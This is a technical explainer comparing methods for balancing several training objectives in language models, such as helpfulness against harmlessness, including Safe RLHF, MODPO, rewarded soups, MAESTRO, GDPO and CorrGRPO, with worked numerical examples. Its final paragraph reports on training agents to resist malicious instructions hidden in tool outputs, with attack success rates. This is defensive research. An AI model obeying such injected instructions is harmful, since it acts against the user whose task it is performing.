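Suppose a policy can write only three responses to a prompt, and they score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for helpfulness and harmlessness. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $4$ and $10(1-w)$. One of the two extreme responses always totals at least 5, so (4, 4) never has the highest total, whatever the weights. It would be selected under a rule that maximizes the minimum score, because its minimum is 4 and the other two have a minimum of 0.

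The wasp-nest example doesn't have this problem. The compromise answer scored 7 and 8, a total of 15, while the risky answer and the refusal each totalled 13. If the compromise had scored 6 and 6, it would still have been on the front, but no choice of weights would have given it the highest weighted total.

Weights also give poor control over which of the three responses is chosen. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from (0, 10) to (10, 0), with nothing in between. Rame and colleagues cite this sensitivity as one reason that training separate policies requires many closely spaced weightings.

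The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the switch more gradual, but the best policy still doesn't favor the compromise. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses the same probability, the weights are equal and $\beta=1$. The best policy then writes each extreme response 42% of the time and the compromise 16% of the time, down from 33% before training.

One defense of weighted sums is that (4, 4) isn't worth choosing, because a policy that writes each extreme response half the time averages (5, 5), which is better on both dimensions. If a developer can mix policies freely, the set of achievable averages is convex, and each point on its front can be reached with some weighting. As Lee and colleagues note, this is an idealization for any single model.

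The reply works if only averages matter, as they might for the cost of running the model. But each user gets only one response, so under the mixture half the users get (10, 0), half get (0, 10), and nobody gets (5, 5). Refusing one user doesn't protect another who follows dangerous instructions. The order of the calculation therefore matters. Averaging the mixture's scores and then taking the minimum gives 5, but taking each response's minimum and then averaging gives 0, compared with 4 for the compromise.

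Maximizing the minimum treats (4, 4) and (4, 100) as equally good. It also depends even more on comparable scales, since a dimension scored on a lower range than the others will always be the minimum.

### A limit in place of a weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. *Safe RLHF* therefore maximizes helpfulness under a limit on harm. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. The cost is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. To fix the zero point, the cost model is trained on safety labels as well as comparisons. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero.

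The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le b$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $b$ is the limit. To enforce the limit, training subtracts $\lambda(\mathbb{E}[c]-b)$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that changes as training goes on:

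$$\ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\eta\,\lambda\,(\bar c-b)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the moving average of recent costs, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In the second and third of the three training rounds, the limit was −3 and $\eta$ was 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is two points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −5, it falls to 0.92. Training therefore puts more weight on safety while the average cost is over the limit and shifts towards helpfulness once it is under.

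A policy can meet a limit on average harm and still produce dangerous responses. If nine responses score −5 for harm and a tenth scores +15, the average is −3 and the policy meets the limit, although one response in ten is extremely harmful. A gated reward applies the limit to each response by giving credit for helpfulness only when that response is safe.

The researchers compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those of the changing multiplier. This doesn't prove that a limit is better than a weight, because a multiplier that settles at 1.4, for example, gives the same objective from then on as a fixed weight of 1.4. The advantage could come from adjusting the weight during training, or from finding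 a value that the seven fixed weights missed.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. Each round also added new preference data, and the last two added prompts that had elicited harmful responses from the previous model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that make the limit stricter or apply it at a different stage. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the case where nine responses are safe and one is terrible. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged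 and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

### Preference pairs with a margin

DPO trains directly on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred, so there is no reward score to which a developer could add a weighted harmlessness score. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) solves this with MODPO, which trains on pairs labelled for one dimension and uses reward models for the rest.

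Take helpfulness labels and a harmlessness score $s$, and let $a$ be the weight on helpfulness. For the best policy under the weighted sum, $a h+(1-a)s$ equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $h$ is the unknown helpfulness score. Solving for $h$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{a}\left[\beta\log\frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}-(1-a)(s_w-s_l)\right]\right)$$

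Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the probability ratios from the DPO loss, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the harmlessness scores of the two responses. The *margin* is the weighted difference between those scores. When all the weight is on helpfulness, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Suppose 73% of annotators find a risky answer more helpful than a careful one, which implies that it scores one point higher on helpfulness, and suppose it scores two points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, the best policy has $\beta\log(\rho_{\text{risky}}/\rho_{\text{careful}})=0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$, so it shifts probability towards the careful answer despite the majority's labels. At the start of training, a label that favours the careful answer produces an update about seven times as strong as one that favours the risky answer, so the 27% of labels that favour the careful answer outweigh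 the other 73%.

This reversal happens only if some labels favour the careful answer, on this pair or on similar ones. If every label favours the risky answer, the margin weakens the updates but never changes their direction. Datasets often contain only one label per pair, so MODPO depends on the policy generalizing across pairs.

MODPO takes much less compute than reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8 for safety, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 for long answers to factual questions. In tests with simulated safety feedback, MODPO's front was at least as good, and it consistently beat simply adding two weighted DPO losses. Zhou and colleagues used automatic evaluators throughout, so the results don't show whether people would agree. Each weighting still needs its own model, and MODPO has the same best policy as the weighted sum, so it misses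 the same compromises.

### When the gradients pull apart

Adding two weighted DPO losses can fail because a single update may improve one objective and damage the other. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the model's parameters the opposite way. If the two gradients point in sufficiently different directions, a step against their weighted sum lowers one loss and raises the other.

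Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients of its helpfulness and harmlessness losses are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.6,0.8)$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gradient is $g_0=(0.68,0.16)$. A gradient descent step along $-g_0$ with a small step size $\eta$ lowers the helpfulness loss by about $0.68\eta$ and raises the harmlessness loss by about $0.28\eta$.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, propose RACO, which corrects the combined gradient before each update. It builds on an older method that looks near $g_0$ for the direction that does most for whichever objective would improve least. The method first finds correction weights $p_i$, which add up to one, by minimizing

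$$G_p\cdot g_0+\epsilon\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|,\qquad G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$$

It then adds a correction in the direction of $G_p$, with length $\epsilon\|g_0\|$. In the example with $\epsilon=0.4$, all the correction weight goes to harmlessness, and the new gradient is about $(0.51,0.38)$. A step now lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.51 and leaves the harmlessness loss almost unchanged.

The older method can overcorrect towards an objective that the developer cares little about. RACO therefore caps each correction weight $p_i$ at the developer's weight $w_i$. If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2. RACO then rescales the correction to its full length, so this clipping changes only the direction. When all the correction weight falls on one objective, as in the example above, clipping has no effect.

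Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a point where no small change improves every objective. Ordinary training on the weighted loss has the same guarantee, because it converges to a point where the weighted gradient is zero, and any small step from there that improves one objective must hurt another. The argument for using RACO instead of ordinary training therefore depends on its experiments.

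One experiment trained models on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, labelled for quality and conciseness. The two labels preferred opposite summaries in 60% of the pairs. When the objectives had unequal weights, two competing methods generally improved the objective with more weight and hurt the other, while RACO improved both. The experiment measured how strongly each model favoured the preferred summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, which doesn't test the summaries the model writes itself.

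GPT-5.1 compared RACO-trained models' responses to safety prompts with competitors' responses, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won 79% of the time in one of the 24 comparisons but less than half the time in at least six. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 166. With 166 independent judgments, any win rate from 42% to 58% could be due to chance, so only about half of the comparisons show a clear lead for RACO, and none shows a clear loss. The researchers also chose $\epsilon$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, and a developer would have to do the same.

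### One policy for each trade-off, or one for all

So far the developer has chosen one trade-off. The simplest way to let users choose is to train a policy for each weighting, but the number of weightings grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two dimensions, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

*Rewarded soups*, the method of Rame and colleagues, needs only one training run per dimension. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of a policy trained for helpfulness and one trained for harmlessness, a user who wants 70% helpfulness gets a model with parameters $0.7\theta_1+0.3\theta_2$. This works because both policies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks would normally produce a model that performs badly. The method assumes that a merged model's score on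 each reward is at least the same weighted average of the separate models' scores. If two policies average (8, 2) and (2, 8), an equal merge should average at least (5, 5). Picking one of the two policies at random for each response would also average (5, 5), but the merged model can write responses that compromise between the two rewards.

Merging did about as well as training a separate policy for each weighting. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For news summaries, the area was 0.367 for the merged models and 0.340 for the separately trained ones. For Reddit summaries, it was 1.176 and 1.186. A merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but a service that merges for every query has to store all the original policies and use extra compute to merge them.

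*Multi-objective decoding* mixes the policies' outputs instead of their parameters. At each step, it raises each policy's next-token probabilities to the power of that policy's weight, then multiplies the results together. Suppose a wasp-nest answer can begin with "Spray" or "Wait". The helpful policy gives these 80% and 20%, and the harmless policy gives them 10% and 90%. With weights of ½ each, "Spray" gets $\sqrt{0.8\times0.1}=0.28$ and "Wait" gets $\sqrt{0.2\times0.9}=0.42$, which rescale to 40% and 60%. For complete responses, this product is exactly the best policy under the weighted sum, provided that each policy is the best one for its own reward and that all had the same starting model and drift penalty. Applying it token by token is an approximation. As Lee and colleagues point out, every policy has to run at every step, so two dimensions roughly double the computation needed to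 generate a response.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

A single policy can also read the weights from its prompt. Gupta and colleagues train one with MO-ODPO, which repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random set of weights and write it at the start of the prompt.
2. Sample two responses and score them on every dimension. The reward models don't see the weights.
3. Label the response with the higher weighted total as preferred.
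4. Make a DPO update on the pair.

Changing the weights can therefore reverse which of the same two responses the policy is trained to favour. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the wasp-nest answer without precautions scores 8.0 and the refusal scores 4.4. With 20%, the answer scores 5.0 and the refusal scores 8.6. The policy's preference therefore has to depend on the weights in the prompt. MO-ODPO uses only the order of the two totals, so the size of the gap between them has no effect.

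On Anthropic's assistant data and on Reddit summaries, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of the competing methods, except for merged policies that also used online DPO, which scored higher on each single objective but offered worse compromises between them. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, the policy scored much the same whatever the weights, even after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their setup rather than the method, because they used a smaller model and trained only a small set of added parameters. If the starting model writes two similar responses, changing the weights rarely changes which one scores higher, so training does little to make the policy depend on the weights.

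Some methods put target scores in the prompt instead of weights. Wang and colleagues object that a user may ask for scores that no response can achieve, such as a 10 for helpfulness and a 1 for verbosity in a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. The model was not trained on anything like that request, so its response may be uncontrolled. Weights avoid this problem because any set of weights has a best available response.

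### MAESTRO: training on the weights that the policy serves worst

A policy that reads weights from its prompt must be trained on a range of them. Gupta and colleagues drew weights from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. For two dimensions, its parameters $\alpha=(1,1)$ make every split equally likely, $(5,5)$ favours nearly even splits, and $(0.5,0.5)$ favours splits that put most of the weight on one dimension. Lee and colleagues found that $(5,5)$ worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness.

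Training on a fixed distribution of weightings can also raise scores for common weightings while lowering them for rare ones. Suppose a change in the policy raises the weighted score by one point for 90% of weightings and lowers it by one point for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so training on the average favors the change, even if that 10% already had the lowest scores.

MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, adjusts the distribution during training. Its objective is

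$$\max_\theta\;\min_\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w\cdot J(\theta,w)\big]$$

where $J(\theta,w)$ is the list of average scores that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gets when its prompt states the weights $w$. Each round of training has two parts. First, the method draws eight sets of weights, scores one response for each, and moves $\alpha$ towards weights with low totals. It uses the soft ranks described earlier for this step, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. It then draws 64 new sets of weights from the updated distribution and trains the policy on the original, unranked rewards with PPO. A typical prompt begins "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

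The total for a given weighting can be low because the policy performs poorly for that weighting or because even the best possible response scores low. Measuring how far the total falls below the best achievable one would separate the two cases, but would require training a separate policy for comparison.

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO against four methods that take less compute than training separate policies. Bone Soups merges policies that were each trained on an uneven mixture of rewards, Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea feeds the weights into added layers of the model. The table gives the hypervolume of each front and each method's weighted score on the weighting it did worst on. Higher is better for both. The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

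| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, BeaverTails | Worst weighting, BeaverTails | Hypervolume, summaries | Worst weighting, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.293 | 0.923 | −0.274 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.407 | 1.470 | **−0.184** |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.024 | 1.321 | −0.244 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.315 | 0.790 | −0.618 |
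| MAESTRO | **8.95** | **10.59** | **0.760** | **1.478** | −0.282 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO leads by far more than the variation between its five runs, and it still led when reward models not used in training re-scored the responses. For humour and helpfulness, its worst weighting scored 1.084, compared with 0.665 for Bone Soups. That gain came largely from adjusting the distribution, since none of the three fixed distributions covered the front as well. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the best fixed distribution covered a similar range with somewhat lower scores.

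The results on summaries are much weaker. MAESTRO led in hypervolume by 0.008, far less than the standard deviation of 0.111 across its own runs. It came fourth of five on the worst weighting and third on the average score across all weightings (0.604, behind Panacea at 0.670 and Bone Soups at 0.645). Summary quality and faithfulness barely conflict, so few weightings are harder than others and MAESTRO has little to correct.

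Training a separate policy for each of 11 weightings took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 each, so MAESTRO covers the whole range in roughly the GPU time needed for one. Lee and colleagues say that it matches or exceeds the separate policies, but they show this only in plots and leave those policies out of their tables of repeated runs. MAESTRO also trains on a weighted sum, so it isn't guaranteed to reach compromises like (4, 4).

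### Who should set the weights

When a developer fixes the weights before training, engineers make the choice, and users can't easily see it. Rame and colleagues argue that this reduces transparency and can misrepresent marginalized groups. They prefer to train for a range of trade-offs and choose among them afterwards, when people can compare the results.

Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 80% of users put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the other 20% want the reverse, so the average weight on helpfulness is 0.68. The table shows how three of the wasp-nest answers score under each set of weights.

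| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Score with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, no precautions | **8.0** | 5.0 | **7.40** |
| Shorter, with precautions | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7.32 |
| Advises pest control | 4.4 | **8.6** | 5.24 |

The answer without precautions narrowly scores highest under the average weights, but the minority likes it least. Switching to the answer with precautions would lower the score for each majority user by 0.8 points and raise it for each minority user by 2.8. If everyone could set their own weights, the score would be 8.0 for the majority and 8.6 for the minority.

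A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons has the same effect without anyone choosing a weight. Wang and colleagues describe three users, two of whom prefer one response while the third prefers a more concise one. The reward model learns the majority's preference and not the third user's. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, add that the people who use a model may differ from those who labelled its training data, for example in where they live. They mention an alternative, which is to learn several reward models for different groups and train the policy to maximize the lowest score among the groups. In the wasp-nest table, that rule would choose the answer with precautions. MAESTRO's objective looks similar, but it protects weightings rather than people, and a weighting that nobody wants gets the same protection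 as one that a fifth of users want.

One of the example prompts from Lee and colleagues asks how to make a bomb. If users could set every weight, someone who wanted the answer would set the weight for harmlessness to zero. A bomb endangers people who had no say in the weights, whereas a wasp nest mostly endangers the user. A developer could let users choose the weights for qualities such as length, humour and detail, but keep a limit on harm that no prompt can change.

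## Training on groups of rollouts with several rewards

The weights don't fully determine how much each score affects training. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the mean total reward of the prompt's rollouts and dividing by their standard deviation. This division can cancel a weight or hide the difference between one success and two. Researchers have proposed several replacements for it, and each solves some of these problems and adds others.

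### Adding the rewards first, or normalizing them first

Suppose a program gives each answer to a mathematics problem two rewards of 0 or 1, one for being correct and one for staying within a length limit, and the policy generates two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by one less than the number of rollouts), so GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. When the other answer meets neither requirement, an answer that meets both therefore gets no more reinforcement than an answer that meets one.

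Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward separately within the group and only then add the results:

$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for rollout $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and $w_k$ is the weight on reward $k$. A reward that is the same for every rollout contributes zero. A last step subtracts the mean of $A_i$ over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge. The table omits this last step and lists each answer's reward for correctness, then its reward for length.

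| First answer | Second answer | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO separates the second row from the first, but it still gives zero advantages in the last row, where one answer is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong. The first answer gets +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for length, and the second gets the reverse. With equal weights, the advantages also cancel in a three-rollout example from Liu and colleagues, where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), although they state that GDPO yields non-zero advantages there. Each rollout earns exactly one of the two rewards, so its normalized scores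 are exact opposites. Only unequal weights can make the advantages non-zero, and they would also do so under GRPO.

In larger groups, GDPO breaks some ties in favor of the answer that meets the rarer criterion. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and one is both wrong and too long. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, +0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer +0.63 and the two short ones +0.37, because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. If two answers were correct but too long and only one was short but wrong, the wrong answer would get the higher advantage.

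GDPO's advantages may differ little from GRPO's when the scores already have similar spreads, as they do for the four wasp-nest answers. The standard deviations are 2.18 for helpfulness and 2.17 for both harmlessness and truthfulness. Before the batch step, GDPO's advantages are +0.22 for the dangerous answer (detailed, without precautions), +0.24 for the refusal, +1.15 for the compromise and −1.62 for the answer with the false claim. GRPO's were +0.23, +0.23, +1.15 and −1.61. Under both methods, the dangerous answer and the refusal get almost the same reinforcement.

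### Results on tool calls and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, with four rollouts per question. One reward was 1 if the format was right and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, based on whether the model called the right tool with the right inputs. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
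|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also distinguishes totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2), with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But the model trained that way never learned the format, so keeping more distinctions between rollouts is not enough. The ranges of the two rewards may matter more, since correctness can change the plain total by six points and format by only one. GDPO gives both rewards the same spread. A GRPO run with the format reward multiplied by six would show how much of GDPO's improvement over GRPO comes from this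 rescaling.

For mathematics, the researchers gave one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens, and sampled 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and, in brackets, the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
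| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across these three models and five sets of problems, GDPO produced fewer over-length answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. The evidence for GDPO's advantage is therefore stronger on length than on mathematical accuracy. On AIME, all three models were less accurate after GDPO training than before it, although their answers were far shorter.

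Adding a third reward also had a drawback. In programming tasks with rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Adding a reward for code that runs without errors reduced GDPO's share of programs with errors on every set, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them. But its pass rates also fell, by up to 3.3 points, and its lead over GRPO in pass rates almost disappeared.

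### Paying the easy reward only when the hard one is met

In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped. A policy can learn to write less much faster than it can learn to solve competition problems. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and did not always increase it. The policy clearly began to write longer answers only when the weight was 0.25.

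GRPO's normalization can cancel a reward's weight. If the answers to a problem are all wrong or all right, their total rewards differ only by the length reward times its weight, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight. The short answers then get the same advantage whether the weight is 1 or 0.25. This may explain only part of the result here, because the researchers also used dynamic sampling, a filter that usually discards such groups.

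Their remedy is a *gated reward*, which pays for brevity only when the answer is correct.

| Answer | Total with separate rewards | Total with a gated length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Right but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards, a short wrong answer gets the same total reward as a long correct one, and the gate removes that tie. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. AIME has 30 problems, so this 4.6-point gain amounts to less than one and a half problems. The gate also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain probably comes from letting the model reason for longer. Elsewhere, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a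 loss of 0.4. The clearer benefit was control over length. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the number of long answers, as a developer would expect.

A gate can also resolve a conflict between safety and helpfulness that normalization does not. Suppose each wasp-nest answer gets its helpfulness score only if it scores at least 7 for harmlessness. The detailed answer without precautions loses its 9 points for helpfulness, so its total drops from 21 to 12 and its GRPO advantage from +0.23 to −1.49. The refusal gets an advantage of +0.65 and the compromise +1.13. OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety, which has a similar effect but reduces the credit gradually instead of at a threshold.

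The policy must already pass the gate some of the time. If 2% of rollouts pass, 72% of groups of 16 contain no passing rollout. The gated reward is zero for every rollout in those groups, so the policy learns nothing from it.

### When a score hardly varies

GDPO gives every reward the same spread within each group, however small its original spread. Suppose a judge also scores the wasp-nest answers for politeness. All four are equally polite, but through random variation the judge gives 8.1 to the answer with the false claim and 8.0 to the others. GDPO turns this 0.1-point difference into scores of +1.73 for the false answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

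| Answer | GDPO with three scores | GDPO with politeness added |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, no precautions | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| Advises pest control | +0.24 | −0.34 |
| Shorter, with precautions | +1.15 | +0.57 |
| Contains a false claim | −1.62 | +0.11 |

The update now slightly reinforces the false answer. The extra score would barely affect GRPO on the plain sum, which would still give that answer an advantage of −1.60. Adding 0.5 to the standard deviation of politeness before dividing would shrink the +1.73 to +0.14, and a developer could do the same for every score.

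In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) give evidence that low-variance groups harm training. They trained agents on puzzles, navigation and mathematics with a single total reward, and sorted prompts into six bins by how much the reward varied among rollouts. Prompts with almost no variation still produced sizeable updates, but these contained almost no useful information about the task. When the researchers trained only on the prompts with the highest variance, GRPO's best success rate, averaged over four tasks, rose by 3.7 points.

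Wang and colleagues didn't test separate normalization of several rewards, and their results only partly support the idea that dividing by the standard deviation is to blame. A version of GRPO without that division gained just 0.8 points from the filter, as the idea predicts. But PPO, which doesn't normalize within groups of rollouts, gained 6.9. Wang and colleagues emphasize another cause: when rewards hardly differ, the penalties for drifting from the starting model and for losing variety make up most of the update and push the policy the same way whatever the prompt.

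High variance doesn't prove that a signal is useful. In a navigation task, the filter stopped helping once chance determined most of the agent's movements, because the differences in reward then reflected luck. An erratic judge would cause the same problem, so a developer should measure the judge's reliability before using the filter.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book-length log of training runs on a small budget, provides less controlled evidence against normalizing each reward separately. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with five rewards: overlap with the reference answer, support from the retrieved text, search cost, redundant searches and unnecessary actions. All four versions with separate normalization did worse than one that used a single gated total. The first failed, the second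 was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma calls the method GDPO but says it is not Nvidia's, although the central step is the same. The versions are hard to compare because Verma gives no scores for the first two, one run stopped for lack of memory, and the successful run combined its gated total with a technique that keeps the policy's outputs varied. According to Verma, the rewards were correlated, so normalizing them separately made their gradients conflict. That can't be the whole explanation, because rewards that rise together reinforce one another when added. Verma's explanation may apply to search cost, since a thorough search tends to improve the answer but lose points for expense. Dilution is a simpler explanation, because when five rewards have equal spreads, the reward for a correct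 answer carries only a fifth of the total weight.

In the failed runs, the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell, which makes it a useful warning sign. Verma suggests saving the model and intervening when the number exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, a threshold based only on these runs.

### CorrGRPO: dividing by the correlations

GRPO's denominator already depends on how the rewards move together. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so rewards that rise and fall together make the total vary more and shrink the advantages. But a reward with large numbers dominates that sum. In an example with three rewards from Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, one reward accounts for 91% of it, although the other two are the ones that are strongly correlated. CorrGRPO therefore replaces the covariances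 with correlations:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_l (r_{l,i}-\bar r_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m \hat\rho_{lm}}}$$

Here $r_{l,i}$ is the weighted reward $l$ for rollout $i$, $\bar r_l$ is its group average, and $\hat\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group. Each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, and a reward that doesn't vary counts as zero. For two rewards, the denominator is $\sqrt{2+2\hat\rho}$, which is about 1.41 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are identical. If there is only one reward, adding an exact copy of it doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the advantage stays the same.

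CorrGRPO and GDPO therefore give different results on the example that motivated GDPO. For totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2), CorrGRPO gives advantages of ±0.5 both times. It counts two rewards that always agree as one piece of evidence, while GDPO counts them as two. Which is better depends on whether the rewards measure separate achievements or the same one twice. A group of two rollouts can't show which is the case, because any two rewards that vary within it have a correlation of +1 or −1. Even with 16 rollouts, chance alone can easily move CorrGRPO's denominator for two unrelated rewards between 1 and 1.73.

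The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so within a group CorrGRPO multiplies every GRPO advantage by the same number. This changes how much each prompt contributes to the update but not how that prompt's rollouts rank, so tied rollouts stay tied. Redundant scores also keep their extra influence over other dimensions. If two scores both measure helpfulness and a third measures harmlessness, helpfulness still counts twice. Merging the two helpfulness scores before training would fix that.

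Hu and colleagues tested the method on programming with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, speed, running without errors and passing every test. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks, and the number solved out of 228 on the benchmark that matches the training data.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO | Solved of 228 (GRPO, GDPO, CorrGRPO) |
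|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% | 7, 8, 9 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% | 15, 16, 20 |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% | 28, 25, 33 |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% | 36, 37, 55 |

CorrGRPO has the highest average at every size, with a substantial lead at 7 billion parameters, but the correlations may not be the reason. GRPO and GDPO both magnify small differences in reward, while CorrGRPO's denominator doesn't shrink when the rewards barely vary. In the politeness example, CorrGRPO would leave the difference at a tenth of a point. Testing GRPO without division by the standard deviation would separate the two explanations, but the main programming comparison doesn't include it. Putting CorrGRPO's denominator into GDPO's final batch step lowered GDPO's average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

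Rewards can also conflict. Hu and colleagues trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, with one reward for finishing the task and another for resisting the attack. On a separate benchmark, a combined measure of both goals rose from 31.4% with GRPO to 47.9% with CorrGRPO for one 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In the training environment, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the two smaller CorrGRPO models than against their GRPO counterparts (1.5% versus 0%, and 1.3% versus 0.3%).

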